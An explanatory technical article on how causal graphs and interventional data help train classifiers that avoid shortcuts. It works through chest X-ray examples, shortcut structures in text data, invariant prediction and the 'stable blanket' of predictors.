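# Causal graphs and interventional data for training robust classifiers

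## Attributes, causal graphs and interventions

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as an image, a passage of text or a row of measurements, to a category. Engineers usually train one by gathering examples that people have labelled and adjusting the program until its answers match the labels. The labels record attributes, which are properties such as "smiling" for a face or "toxic" for a comment. The attribute the classifier has to predict is called its target. Attributes seldom vary independently. If the target is correlated with another attribute in the training examples, a classifier can learn to predict the target from that other attribute, and it will then make mistakes on examples where the two don't occur together.

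Research on causal graphs and interventional data approaches this problem by considering how the examples were produced. A causal graph is a diagram of which attributes influence which. Interventional data are examples collected while someone sets an attribute from outside, so that it no longer depends on its usual causes. The graph shows which associations an outside change will break, and the data give the classifier some examples in which the association is already broken. The notation dates back at least to the 1920s, when the geneticist Sewall Wright was combining equations with diagrams of arrows.

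### A chest X-ray

Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025), in *Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift*, give the example of a diagnostic system that receives a chest X-ray, X. The X-ray may show inflammation of the air sacs, A, which points to pneumonia. It may also show fluid around the lungs, B, known as pleural effusion. The system's target is A.

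Inflammation can cause the fluid, because white blood cells drawn to the infection injure the lining of small blood vessels and the vessels leak. Only some pneumonia patients develop it. *Analysis of clinical characteristics and risk factors of community-acquired pneumonia* cites a survey of 13 hospital sites in China in which 1,169 of 4,781 pneumonia patients (24.5%) had an effusion. Fluid can also occur without pneumonia. The review *Infective Pleural Effusions* reports more than 50 recognised causes, of which heart failure is the most common.

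A structural causal model turns this description into equations. Each variable gets one equation, which makes it a deterministic function of its direct causes and a noise term:

A := f(U)

B := g(A, V)

X := h(A, B, W)

The noise terms stand for everything the model leaves unexplained. U covers whatever determines whether a patient's lungs are inflamed. V covers heart failure and other sources of fluid, as well as whatever makes some cases of pneumonia leak fluid and others not. W might include the patient's build and posture and the machine's settings. In the basic version of the model, the three terms are independent of one another.

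The sign := means "takes its value from" and applies in one direction only. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, explains that an ordinary equals sign does not show this direction. If a symptom equals some multiple of a disease plus noise, we can rearrange the equation to put the disease alone on the left, which looks as if the symptom causes the disease. The arrows of the graph prevent that misreading. Here they run from A to B, from A to X, and from B to X.

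The vocabulary for graphs comes from family trees. A is a parent of B, B is a child of A, and X is a child of both. The descendants of a variable are all the variables reachable from it by following arrows forward, so B and X are descendants of A, while X has none. Pearl points out that leaving an arrow out is a stronger claim than drawing one, because a missing arrow means zero influence, while an arrow allows for an influence of any size. This graph has no arrow from B to A, which means assuming that fluid around the lungs never inflames the air sacs. A lung specialist might qualify that assumption, and much of what follows would change if the specialist were right.

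A confounder is a common cause of two variables. Suppose that frailty made both inflammation and fluid more likely, each by a separate route. If the model left out frailty, its effects would be included in both noise terms, U and V, which would then no longer be independent. A and B would be associated partly because of the arrow between them and partly because of frailty.

### Seeing fluid and setting it

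Two variables are independent when knowing one doesn't help predict the other, or in symbols when P(A, B) = P(A) × P(B). They are conditionally independent given a third variable when the same holds among cases that share a value of the third. If we extend the graph so that exposure to a germ causes inflammation and inflammation causes fluid, exposure and fluid will be associated in the population. Among patients whose lungs are equally inflamed, though, knowing who was exposed doesn't help predict who has fluid, provided the germ causes fluid only through inflammation.

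A numerical example makes the effect of an intervention easier to see. Suppose 30% of the patients who come for an X-ray have inflamed lungs, and fluid appears in 40% of those patients and 5% of the rest. *No culture?*, a paper on diagnostic tests, quotes the 40% as an estimate for pneumonias treated in hospital; the other two figures are invented. Fluid is then good evidence of inflammation, because 77% of patients with fluid have inflamed lungs, compared with 21% of patients without fluid.

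No clinic could decide by coin toss who has fluid, but we can do this in the model by replacing the equation B := g(A, V) with B := coin and leaving the other two equations alone. This replacement is an intervention. A no longer appears in the equation for B, so we remove the arrow from A to B. B does not appear in the equation for A, so 30% of patients still have inflamed lungs.

| Patients with | Observational | Coin toss decides B |
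|---|---|---|
| Inflammation and fluid | 12% | 15% |
| Inflammation only | 18% | 15% |
| Fluid only | 3.5% | 35% |
| Neither | 66.5% | 35% |

In the right-hand column inflammation is as common among patients with fluid as among those without, 30% in each group. The general argument takes two lines. Because each variable depends directly only on its parents, the observational distribution splits into one factor per equation:

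P(A, B, X) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(X | A, B)

The intervention swaps the middle factor for a distribution Q(B) in which A plays no part:

P(A) × Q(B) × P(X | A, B)

Summing over all possible pictures leaves P(A) × Q(B), so A and B are independent. The coin also removes any influence that frailty or another confounder had on B, because it replaces everything that used to determine B.

The last factor, P(X | A, B), is the same in both lines, so a chest with fluid and no inflammation looks the same on film as before. But such films are now ten times as common, and films of healthy chests about half as common. The distribution of X has therefore changed, even though the process that produces X from A and B has not. A feature that predicted A only through the old association between A and B was useful in training but is now a useless shortcut.

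B still matters to someone reading a film. Suppose a white patch appears whenever a patient has inflammation (A), fluid (B) or both. When the coin decides B, 46% of patients with a patch have inflammation. If a second test rules out fluid, inflammation is certain. If the test confirms fluid, the probability of inflammation falls to 30%, its rate in the population. A and B are therefore dependent among patients with the same film, even though they are independent in the population. Pearl gives a simpler example, in which two fair coins are independent until someone reports that at least one landed tails.

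An intervention on A, by contrast, would have preserved the association, because changing a variable affects its descendants in the graph. If a coin flip determined which patients had inflamed lungs, 40% of those with inflammation and 5% of the others would still develop fluid.

The direction of the arrow therefore matters, but we cannot infer it from the left-hand column. A model with the arrow reversed produces exactly the same column if 15.5% of patients get fluid first, and inflammation then develops in 77% of those patients and 21% of the rest. In that model, setting B by coin toss would cut no arrows, and fluid would remain excellent evidence of inflammation. More patients would not help, because both models predict the same data. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (Ni, 2026) reviews assumptions about noise and functional form that allow observational data to determine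 the direction. Without assumptions about the functions, data on yes-or-no attributes narrow the graph down only to a class of graphs that imply the same conditional independences (*Causal Models*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018). With just A and B, that class includes both directions, so the direction has to come from medical knowledge or an intervention.

### Hard, soft and real interventions

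The coin toss is a hard intervention because it removes every influence that the parents had on the variable. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) reserves the term for fixing a variable at a constant, as if every patient had fluid. *Interventional Experiment Design for Causal Structure Learning* (2019) also counts forcing a new distribution on the variable, and Ni defines "perfect intervention" in the same way. The wider sense suits classifiers better, because if every interventional film showed fluid, a classifier could not learn from those films that fluid can vary while inflammation stays the same.

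A soft intervention changes how a variable depends on its parents without disconnecting it from them. A drug that halved the chance of an effusion in patients with pneumonia would lower it from 40% to 20%, still well above the 5% in everyone else. The arrow from pneumonia to effusion stays in the graph, and an effusion is still evidence of pneumonia, though weaker.

Doctors can set B, at least in one direction, by draining the fluid through a needle or chest tube. This is a poor hard intervention because they drain when the infection has become complicated, so the choice of whom to drain depends on the state of the lungs, and fluid after treatment still gives information about inflammation. A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning drainage at random. But a tube left in place also appears on the film, so the intervention changes the equation for X as well as the one for B.

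Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025) generalize this problem in *What is causal about causal models and representations?* A causal model predicts the effects of an intervention on B but does not specify which real-world actions count as one. In their example, a theorist holds that A causes B and predicts that forcing B to 5 will leave the distribution of A unchanged. The experimenter forces B to 5 and finds that A has moved to 1. The theorist answers that the experimenter must have disturbed A too and should try again. If that answer is always available, no result can count against the graph. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that if an action counts as intervening only on B whenever the model's prediction comes true, every model that fits the observational data passes. The solution is to specify beforehand, on grounds other than the model's predictions, which actions count as setting B.

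Observational data are examples collected without intervening on any attribute, and interventional data are examples from a period or procedure in which one or more attributes took values independent of their causes. Much real data falls between the two. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (2015) works with environments, which are experimental conditions that each have their own sample and distribution. The differences between them may come from interventions that nobody recorded or precisely controlled. Two environments could be two hospitals, or a hospital and the general population. In the second case the gap is wide, since the source of the 40% figure for hospital pneumonias puts effusions at 2% to 3% of all pneumonias. Some of that gap surely reflects who gets admitted, with no change in how pneumonia causes effusions. Knowing that two samples come from different environments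 is therefore less informative than knowing that a coin flip set B in one of them.

### Columns and pixels

So far A and B have been columns in a table, and much of the theory deals with variables of this kind. For example, a classifier might predict inflammation from columns for fluid, age and temperature. An analyst who distrusts the fluid column can delete it, but deciding which columns to keep is harder. One approach is to look for an invariant set, a group of variables given which the target has the same distribution in every environment.

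When a classifier's only input is the image X, an attribute can't be removed the way a column can be deleted from a table. Fluid and inflammation both affect the pixels, often in the same region, and the classifier must recover one of them from an image that contains both. The training data may well include labels for A and B on every film, but in use the classifier receives only the film.

A neural network recovers attributes through a representation, the vector of numbers it computes from the input just before its final classification layer. Sreekumar and Boddeti's diagnostic system computes one representation for inflammation and another for fluid, and passes each to a separate small classifier. In principle, this makes the system easy to inspect, but both representations are computed from the whole image, so the one for inflammation can also contain information about fluid.

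What ends up in the representation depends on training, and the ordinary method is empirical risk minimisation, or ERM: choose the settings of the network that make the average error on the training examples as small as possible. Write β for the interventional share, the fraction of training examples that are interventional. ERM then minimises

(1 − β) × (average error on observational examples) + β × (average error on interventional examples)

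With β at 0.01, the interventional films carry a hundredth of the weight. The formula uses neither the graph nor the fact that A and B are independent in one group of films and associated in the other. Apart from the weighting, it treats interventional films like any other labelled pictures.

Sreekumar and Boddeti measure how much accuracy a trained classifier loses under an intervention by its relative drop, which is accuracy on observational data minus accuracy on interventional data, divided by accuracy on observational data. In the table above, a crude classifier that predicts inflammation exactly when it detects fluid would be right for 78.5% of patients in the observational column and 50% once the coin decides B, a relative drop of 0.36. A classifier that ignores the film and always predicts "no inflammation" would score 70% in both columns. Its relative drop would be zero, so the relative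 drop means little without the interventional accuracy.

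## How causal relations produce features that predict but do not last

The crude classifier that reported inflammation whenever it detected fluid relied on a shortcut. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on test examples from the training distribution but fail on examples from a different one. The word also refers to the feature behind such a rule, which predicts the target in training but stops doing so after an intervention or other shift. In their toy example, a small network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. During training, the stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left corner and the moons in the other two. The network classified the pictures by position, so it did no better than guessing once position no longer matched shape.

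Shape was the right feature in those training pictures, and position the wrong one, only because of what people wanted the classifier to do. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) illustrates this with photographs of land birds and waterbirds. The water behind a bird is a shortcut if the task is to classify the bird, but when the task is to classify the habitat, the water is the evidence and the bird is the shortcut.

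### Four structures

An attribute B can predict a target A because A causes B, because B causes A, because something else causes both, or because of how someone chose the sample. A training set can look the same in all four cases, but the cases differ in which interventions break the association.

Chest drains are a well-studied case of the target causing the attribute. When air leaks out of a lung and the lung collapses (a pneumothorax), doctors often insert a drain, which then shows on the X-ray. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) examined a dataset in which most of the pneumothorax images showed a drain, so those patients had already been treated. The classifier did far worse on patients without drains, who most need a diagnosis.

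Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, trained pneumothorax classifiers on images in which three quarters of the patients with the condition had a drain and three quarters of the others did not. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is guessing. An ordinarily trained network scored 0.995 where drains and disease occurred together. It scored 0.226 where only the patients without a pneumothorax had drains, so it usually ranked patients without the condition above those with it. A classifier built on a large pretrained medical image model had a milder form of the same fault, overestimating the risk for patients with drains and underestimating it for those without.

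Results from other models are less clear. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) tested a model pretrained on X-rays and medical text. They found an AUROC of 0.840 on images with drains and 0.812 on images without, and they quote 0.940 and 0.770 for an older network. Their own comparison is a weak test of reliance on drains, because each group includes patients with and without a pneumothorax, and a drain that every patient in a group has can't help the model rank those patients. The drain labels were also unreliable.

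Placing drains at random would break this association, as the coin toss did for fluid. Changing only how many patients have a pneumothorax would not break it, because doctors would still drain collapsed lungs.

When the feature instead causes the label, their association survives an intervention on the feature but not one on the label. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) consider a program that predicts how many "helpful" votes a product review will get. An enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer and more detailed review, which readers then find more helpful. If so, making randomly chosen reviewers more enthusiastic would also bring them more votes, and enthusiasm would still predict helpfulness. The association would break if someone set the vote counts directly, as a seller might by buying votes for randomly chosen reviews. It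 would also break if the site forced every review to the same length and detail, provided enthusiasm affected votes only through those two features.

In a causal chain A → B → C, C still predicts B after someone intervenes on B, because the intervention leaves the arrow from B to C in place. Setting C itself removes the information it carries about B. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* describes the same chain but mistakenly warns that C is an unreliable basis for predicting B after an intervention on B.

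Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia well on scans from a number of hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and each hospital had its own rate of pneumonia. The token and pneumonia are associated because the hospital is a common cause of both. Neither causes the other, so setting either one at random breaks the association. Scanning more patients at one hospital and fewer at another changes the strength of the association but does not remove it.

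Selection works differently, because it can create an association that does not exist outside the sample. Veitch and colleagues imagine a training set restricted to films with at least 100 reviews. Suppose there are 100 horror films and 100 romantic comedies, and half of each are good. All the comedies reach 100 reviews, but only the good horror films do. The training set then holds 50 horror films, all good, and 100 comedies, half of them good, so "horror" predicts quality perfectly. Genre and quality are independent among the full 200 films, so a studio that chose its genres by coin toss would change nothing if the same filter came afterwards. Dropping the filter would remove the association, and so would reassigning genres by coin toss after the selection. When researchers gather interventional data, a filter applied after the intervention can restore the dependence that the intervention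 removed.

In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) built three of these structures into text. In one version, the label determined which marker words they inserted. In another, a hidden variable influenced both the label and the marker. In the third, which represented selection, they kept mostly examples in which a second feature agreed with the label. They used ordinary ERM to train only the last layer of a language model, then tested it with the association reversed. The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after the reversal.

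| Source of the shortcut | Amazon reviews (helpful or not) | AG News (four topics) | IMDB plots (thriller or romance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label causes feature | 81.4 → 11.7 | 81.0 → 41.7 | 81.2 → 14.7 |
| Common cause | 86.9 → 50.1 | 86.2 → 24.4 | 74.0 → 62.2 |
| Selection | 84.3 → 54.4 | 92.6 → 75.6 | 79.4 → 20.9 |

Accuracy fell in all nine cases. In the first row, the marker agreed with the label 80% of the time on average, so a rule that used only the marker would have scored about 80% at first and zero once the association was reversed. The Amazon and IMDB classifiers came close to that. The rows can't be used to rank the structures by danger because the planted associations differed in strength. A complete reversal is also harsher than the randomisation that a hard intervention produces.

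### A real relation that misleads

A feature can mislead a classifier even when it is causally related to the target. Sreekumar and Boddeti (2023), in *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them*, write that spurious correlations are often due to confounders and unobserved correlated variables rather than true causal relations. But in the graph they study, A causes B, and the error they look for is a classifier using features of B to predict A. The chest drain and the fluid around the lungs have the same structure. In each case A does cause B, but a classifier that predicts A from B fails once B is set by an intervention.

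A small calculation shows why a learner would choose such a predictor. Suppose A is present in half of all examples and the input contains two cues. A's cue matches A 80% of the time. B's cue always matches B and, because A causes B, matches A 90% of the time. Given A, the errors of the two cues are independent. Multiplying the probabilities gives the observational column below, and the last column gives the same four cases when a coin toss decides B.

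| A's own cue | B's cue | Observational | B randomised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 72% | 40% |
| Right | Wrong | 8% | 40% |
| Wrong | Right | 18% | 10% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2% | 10% |

In the observational data, the cues disagree in 26% of examples, and B's cue is correct in 18 of every 26 disagreements. The best rule therefore follows B's cue when they disagree. Since either cue gives the same answer when they agree, this is equivalent to always following B's cue. This rule scores 90% on the observational data and 50% after B is randomised, a relative drop of 0.44. A rule that uses only A's cue scores 80% both before and after, so its relative drop is zero.

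Even a learner with no defects can produce this result, and it doesn't depend on neural networks' preference for simple features. With observational data alone, 90% is the best possible score, so a classifier judged by accuracy on such data should use B. The rule based on A's own cue scores ten points lower there but avoids a thirty-point loss under the intervention. If nobody will ever set B, the rule that uses B is the better choice. Adding interventional examples to the training data can change which rule scores best.

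### What "spurious" means in language data

Researchers in natural language processing disagree about which correlations should count as spurious, and whether the data or a causal model should decide. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, take the first position, arguing that in a language understanding task every correlation between a single input feature, such as a word, and the label is spurious. The word "amazing" usually signals a positive film review, but negation or sarcasm can reverse its meaning, so a competent reader does not judge by that word alone. They define a competency problem as one in which no single feature carries any information about the label. With two labels, that means P(y | xᵢ) = 0.5 for every feature xᵢ.

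This claim is about testing whether a machine understands language. Gardner and colleagues grant that a system built only to classify real film reviews would benefit from using the word "amazing".

They also show how such correlations arise and why more data won't remove them. Imagine a writer who draws examples from a perfectly balanced source but, whenever "amazing" turns up with a negative label, throws the example away with probability r and draws again. Of the examples containing the word, all the positive ones survive and a fraction 1 − r of the negative ones. The share of positives is then

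1 / (1 + (1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r)

The share is one half when r is 0 and two thirds when r is 0.5. Collecting more examples the same way does not change the share and only makes the imbalance easier to detect.

Gardner and colleagues looked for such imbalances in SNLI, a large set of sentence pairs labelled by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Many words were significantly imbalanced, even after a strict correction for testing 28,000 of them. They then gave single words to a model trained on SNLI. For each label, they compared the 50 words most strongly tied to it with the 50 most weakly tied. The model's average probability for the label was higher for the strongly tied words, by 14.7 percentage points for "implies", 12.5 for "contradicts" and 7.9 for "neither". They acknowledge that one-word inputs are unnatural, but the model had clearly learned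 the imbalance.

Balancing individual words across labels would not remove every misleading feature. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) gives the example of a training set in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. A model can still memorise the pairs, and will then get "not very good" wrong because it contains "very good". If pairs are balanced too, the same problem occurs with triples. Balancing every combination up to the length of the longest text leaves no feature that predicts the label, so the model cannot learn anything from the data.

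Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that the definition groups unlike things together. The paper uses a toy grammar whose sentences have three parts: a subject ("pizza" or "sushi"), a verb phrase ("was" or "was not") and an adjective phrase ("delicious" or "disappointing"). In its causal model, the verb phrase and the adjective phrase affect sentiment, but the subject does not.

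A parameter α sets how strongly a sentence's subject correlates with its sentiment. Positive sentences about pizza and negative ones about sushi each have probability (1 + α)/4, and the other two combinations each have probability (1 − α)/4. If α is 0.6, then 80% of the pizza sentences are positive. But replacing "pizza" with "sushi" in a sentence does not change its sentiment. So a feature can predict the label even when changing the feature would not change the label.

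Conversely, a feature can affect the label while carrying no information about it on its own. An example needs two more parameters, β₊ and β₋. A positive sentence uses "was" with a positive adjective with probability β₊, and otherwise "was not" with a negative one. A negative sentence uses "was" with a negative adjective with probability β₋, and otherwise "was not" with a positive one. The verb phrase alone is uninformative about sentiment only if β₊ = β₋, and the adjective alone only if β₊ = 1 − β₋. Both conditions hold only when β₊ and β₋ equal one half, so that half of all sentences contain a negation. Even then, inserting "not" reverses the sentiment of a sentence.

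Neither property implies the other, and ordinary language will almost never satisfy the balance that Gardner and colleagues require. Eisenstein concludes that a correlation between feature and label is necessary but not sufficient for a spurious correlation in the causal sense, and that identifying the harmful ones takes domain knowledge. This means a statistical test can only produce a list of possibly spurious features, which would include both "pizza" and "delicious". It doesn't refute the sampling result or the measurements on SNLI.

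Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, separate words that are irrelevant to the label from words that are necessary but not sufficient for it, and the difference affects how to test a classifier. Replacing "Titanic" in a review with another title should not change the prediction, but replacing "not" often should, so a test that expects no change would penalise correct predictions. The alternative is to keep the suspect feature and vary the text around it, which can make the examples harder in other ways. When they tested whether a model took heavy word overlap between two sentences as proof that one implied the other, it classified 93.6% of the non-implied pairs correctly on ordinary examples and 56.2% on a purpose-built set with harder grammar. The lower figure reflects both reliance on overlap and difficulty with the passive voice.

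Eisenstein's causal criterion is limited because the toy model behind it covers only text that causes the label. In that model, a correlation that comes from a direct causal link breaks only if words change their meaning. Eisenstein leaves the opposite direction, in which the label causes the text, for later work. When the target causes the feature, as with the drain and the fluid, the link is just as direct, but setting the feature from outside is enough to break the correlation.

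## Which predictors stay accurate after an intervention

Fluid and chest drains help predict lung disease, but they stop helping once an intervention sets their values. We can identify such predictors in advance if we know the causal graph. The theory is easiest to follow for columns in a table, where Y is the target and X₁, X₂ and so on are the other columns. We assume that interventions can change any of the X columns but never act on Y directly.

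### Predicting from causes

The safest columns are the parents of Y, its direct causes. Suppose the equation for the target has the form

Y := g(parents) + ε

where ε is noise with mean zero that does not depend on the parents. A predictor that outputs g(parents) misses by exactly ε on every example, so its mean squared error is the variance of ε. Interventions on the other columns can make some parent values more common and others rarer, but they change neither g nor ε. The error therefore stays the same under all of them, as Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026) point out in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*.

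A yes-or-no target doesn't quite fit this equation. Suppose exposure to a germ is the only recorded cause of inflamed lungs, and that 50% of exposed people and 10% of the rest develop inflammation. The correct probabilities are then 0.5 and 0.1, however many people are exposed. A correct probability q has an average squared error of q(1 − q), which is 0.25 for exposed people and 0.09 for the others. An outbreak therefore raises the classifier's error, even though its rule is still correct, because more people are exposed and their outcomes are harder to predict.

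Predicting from causes is also the best defence against the worst case, at least when interventions can be arbitrarily strong. The linear version takes one step to prove. Let Y be a weighted sum of the columns plus ε, with a weight βⱼ that is zero for every column that isn't a parent. A rival predictor uses weights bⱼ instead. Now imagine an intervention that sets every column to independent noise with mean zero and variance v. The rival's squared error becomes

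Var(ε) + v × Σ (bⱼ − βⱼ)²

This grows without limit as v grows, unless the rival's weights equal the causal ones. Conversely, Bühlmann's *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (2018) treats the causal weights as the solution to a worst-case prediction problem. *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning* (2023) credits the linear uniqueness result to Nicolai Meinshausen and extends it to nonlinear functions.

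The guarantee depends on the target's equation staying the same. If a new strain of the germ inflamed lungs more often, g would change, and no choice of columns would keep the old predictor accurate.

The accuracy of a predictor based on the target's parents also depends on having measured all of them. Suppose a hidden variable H affects both X and Y, with X := H + N and Y := X + H, where H and N are independent and each has variance 1. In observational data the best linear prediction of Y is 1.5X, because a high X is a sign of a high H. Once someone sets X from outside, X carries no information about H and the best prediction is X. *Causality-oriented robustness* (Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb, 2023) works through such cases and finds that, with hidden confounders, the distribution of the target given its causes generally differs between environments.

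Even where the guarantee holds, restricting a classifier to causes can exclude useful evidence. The parents of inflammation are causes such as exposure to germs, while fever, fluid and the X-ray are all effects, so the classifier would have to diagnose pneumonia without using any of those three.

### Invariant sets

The parents of Y form an invariant set, which means that, given their values, Y has the same distribution in every environment. Bühlmann traces this observation to the economist Trygve Haavelmo in 1943. Much later, in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen used it to find causes by looking for invariance. Their method, invariant causal prediction, takes data from several environments and tests every subset of the columns. A subset passes if the data give no significant evidence that the distribution of Y given those columns differs between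 environments. The method reports only the columns that appear in every passing subset.

If each test has a 5% error rate, there is at least a 95% probability that every column on that list is a true parent. The analyst doesn't have to know what the interventions were, only that they did not target Y. However, the list may be short or empty. If the environments are identical, for example, the empty subset also passes, so the method returns an empty list.

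That caution makes sense when looking for causes, but it is a poor way to choose predictors. In *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015) run a similar search but keep the passing subset that predicts best on held-out data. When the environments are identical, their method keeps all the columns. They also prove that, for any invariant set S, the predictor that uses only S has the smallest possible worst-case error over all distributions in which Y depends on the columns in S in the same way as in training. This holds because some of those distributions make all the other columns pure noise, so relying on them there can only increase the error. The main text proves the result for linear models, and an appendix gives a nonlinear version.

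This theorem is limited because the family of distributions it covers depends on S. For example, if the overall frequency of Y never changes, the empty set is invariant, and a constant guess is worst-case optimal over all distributions with that frequency. Kühne and colleagues note that the theorem therefore does not help choose between invariant sets. Training data also cannot show that a set will remain invariant in a new environment. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues acknowledge this, and doubt that anyone could prove much about unseen environments without assuming something like this invariance.

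Worst cases may be rare, so average error matters too. Suppose the data include an effect of the target, Z := γY + noise, whose strength γ varies across environments. If γ averages zero, a predictor that ignores Z has an average error on new environments no higher than that of ordinary regression on the pooled data. If the average is not zero, the proof holds only when γ varies enough. An effect whose strength barely changes can be a useful predictor.

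Varied training data also make ordinary regression partly robust to interventions. *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression* (Pfister, Williams and colleagues, 2019) gives a small model in which Y := X₁ + noise and X₂ := Y + I + noise, where I is a shift that differs between environments and each noise term has variance 1. Least squares on the pooled data gives X₂ a weight of 1 / (2 + Var(I)), which is 0.5 if the environments don't differ and 0.1 if the shift has variance 8. The weight never reaches zero, so a large enough shift in a new environment will still make the predictions inaccurate.

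Some methods, such as invariant risk minimisation, look for a stable function of all the columns instead of a stable subset. An example from Kühne and colleagues shows that this can be more accurate. Let X₁ := Y + δ + noise and X₂ := δ + noise, with δ differing between training environments. The difference X₁ − X₂ cancels δ and predicts Y with a squared error of 2/3, against 1 for the best constant. But if someone later sets X₁ to independent noise, subtracting X₂ no longer cancels δ, and the error rises above 1. The function was stable only because every training intervention had shifted both columns by the same amount.

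### The stable blanket

Within a single environment, a classifier needs only the columns in the Markov blanket of Y, which consists of Y's parents, its children, and its children's other parents. Given these, no other column adds information about Y. The children's other parents are included because they help to interpret the children, just as a test for fluid helped to interpret a white patch on a film.

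Interventions may act directly on some of those children. Pfister and colleagues introduced the stable blanket, the part of the Markov blanket that can still be used for prediction under such interventions. The children of Y that interventions act on directly, and all descendants of those children, are the forbidden columns. The stable blanket consists of the parents of Y, its remaining children, and the other parents of those children.

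Kühne and colleagues illustrate this with a graph of five columns. X₂ causes X₁, and both cause Y. Y causes X₃ and X₄. X₂ also causes X₄, and X₄ causes X₅. Interventions can act on X₁ and X₄.

| Column | Relation to Y | Open to direct intervention | In the stable blanket |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | Parent | Yes | Yes |
| X₂ | Parent | No | Yes |
| X₃ | Child | No | Yes |
| X₄ | Child | Yes | No |
| X₅ | Effect of X₄ | No | No |

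X₁ stays in although interventions can change it, because a change in a cause carries through to Y. X₅ drops out although nobody touches it, because all it contains about Y comes through X₄. The interesting column is X₃. Bayes' rule shows why a predictor can use it:

P(Y | X₁, X₂, X₃) is proportional to P(Y | X₁, X₂) × P(X₃ | Y)

The first factor comes from the equation for Y and the second from the equation for X₃. Interventions on X₁ and X₄ change neither equation, so the left-hand side stays the same. Adding X₄ would bring in a third factor, P(X₄ | Y, X₂), which an intervention on X₄ replaces. In the pneumonia example, a classifier could use fever for the same reason if nobody interfered with patients' temperatures and fluid had no effect on temperature.

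In the linear simulation that Kühne and colleagues run, Y is X₁ + 0.8X₂ plus noise of variance 0.16, so a predictor that uses only the parents has an error of 0.16. The stable blanket also includes X₃, which is 1.2Y plus noise of variance 0.25. For normally distributed noise, the reciprocals of the variances add up to 1/0.16 + 1.2²/0.25 = 12.01, so the stable blanket's error is 1/12.01, or 0.083. X₄ is 1.4Y + 0.55X₂ plus noise of variance only 0.04, which makes it by far the most informative single variable. Adding it lowers the error to 0.016, but the predictor then gives X₄ a weight of 0.57, so a constant shift of size s in X₄ adds (0.57s)² to the error.

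| Columns used | No shift in X₄ | Shift of 0.25 | Shift of 0.5 | Shift of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parents | 0.160 | 0.160 | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| Stable blanket | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| All five | 0.016 | 0.037 | 0.099 | 0.346 |

Predicting from the stable blanket gives half the error of predicting from the parents and is just as robust. It is more accurate than predicting from all the columns only if X₄ shifts by about 0.45 or more.

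Kühne and colleagues used small neural networks to set the perturbations of X₁ and X₄, within a limit, and found the same ordering once the limit was large. In a nonlinear version of the model, the errors of the predictors based on the parents and on the stable blanket also rose a little. For the parents, the rise came entirely from imperfect training on finite data. For the stable blanket, most of it occurred because the perturbations moved Y into a range where X₃ is less informative, which can change the error even when the relation between Y and the blanket stays fixed.

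### What the theorems guarantee

Kühne and colleagues prove three main results about the stable blanket. By Lemma 2, it has the lowest error of all predictors that use no forbidden column, in every environment the interventions can produce. Its error is therefore never higher than that of the parents in the same environment.

The comparison becomes harder when people choose their interventions after seeing the predictor. An insurer might price policies using a car's safety features and colour, both of which correlate with the number of claims. Customers who learn this can fit more safety features, which prevents accidents, or buy a car in a colour that is cheaper to insure, which doesn't. Different predictors provoke different reactions, so a predictor with lower error in each environment won't necessarily do better.

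Theorem 3 shows that the stable blanket does at least as well as the parents against two kinds of opponent. The first tries to make the predictor's error as large as possible. The second tries to raise (or lower) the average prediction, but incurs a penalty for acting, which doesn't depend on the predictor. The proof for the second kind uses the fact that both predictors are conditional averages of Y, so in every environment their average prediction equals the average of Y. The opponent therefore has the same preferences whichever of the two it faces.

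If the opponent has a different aim, the parents can predict Y with lower error than the stable blanket. Suppose the opponent can set X₁ to 0 or 1, Y is 1 with probability 1/2 when X₁ is 0 and 1/3 when X₁ is 1, and X₂ equals X₁ × Y. When X₁ is 1, X₂ equals Y, so the stable blanket makes no errors, while the parents have a squared error of 2/9. When X₁ is 0, both have a squared error of 1/4. An opponent who wants the average squared prediction to be small will set X₁ to 1 against the parents and to 0 against the stable blanket, which gives the parents an error of 2/9 and the stable blanket an error of 1/4.

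Theorem 5 covers predictors that use forbidden columns, which neither earlier result does, but it requires strong interventions. One sufficient condition is that every possible environment has a counterpart in which the blanket columns have the same distribution and the forbidden columns add no information about Y beyond that in the other columns. No predictor can have a lower error than the stable blanket in that counterpart, and the stable blanket has the same error there as in the original environment. Therefore, no predictor can have a lower worst-case error than the stable blanket.

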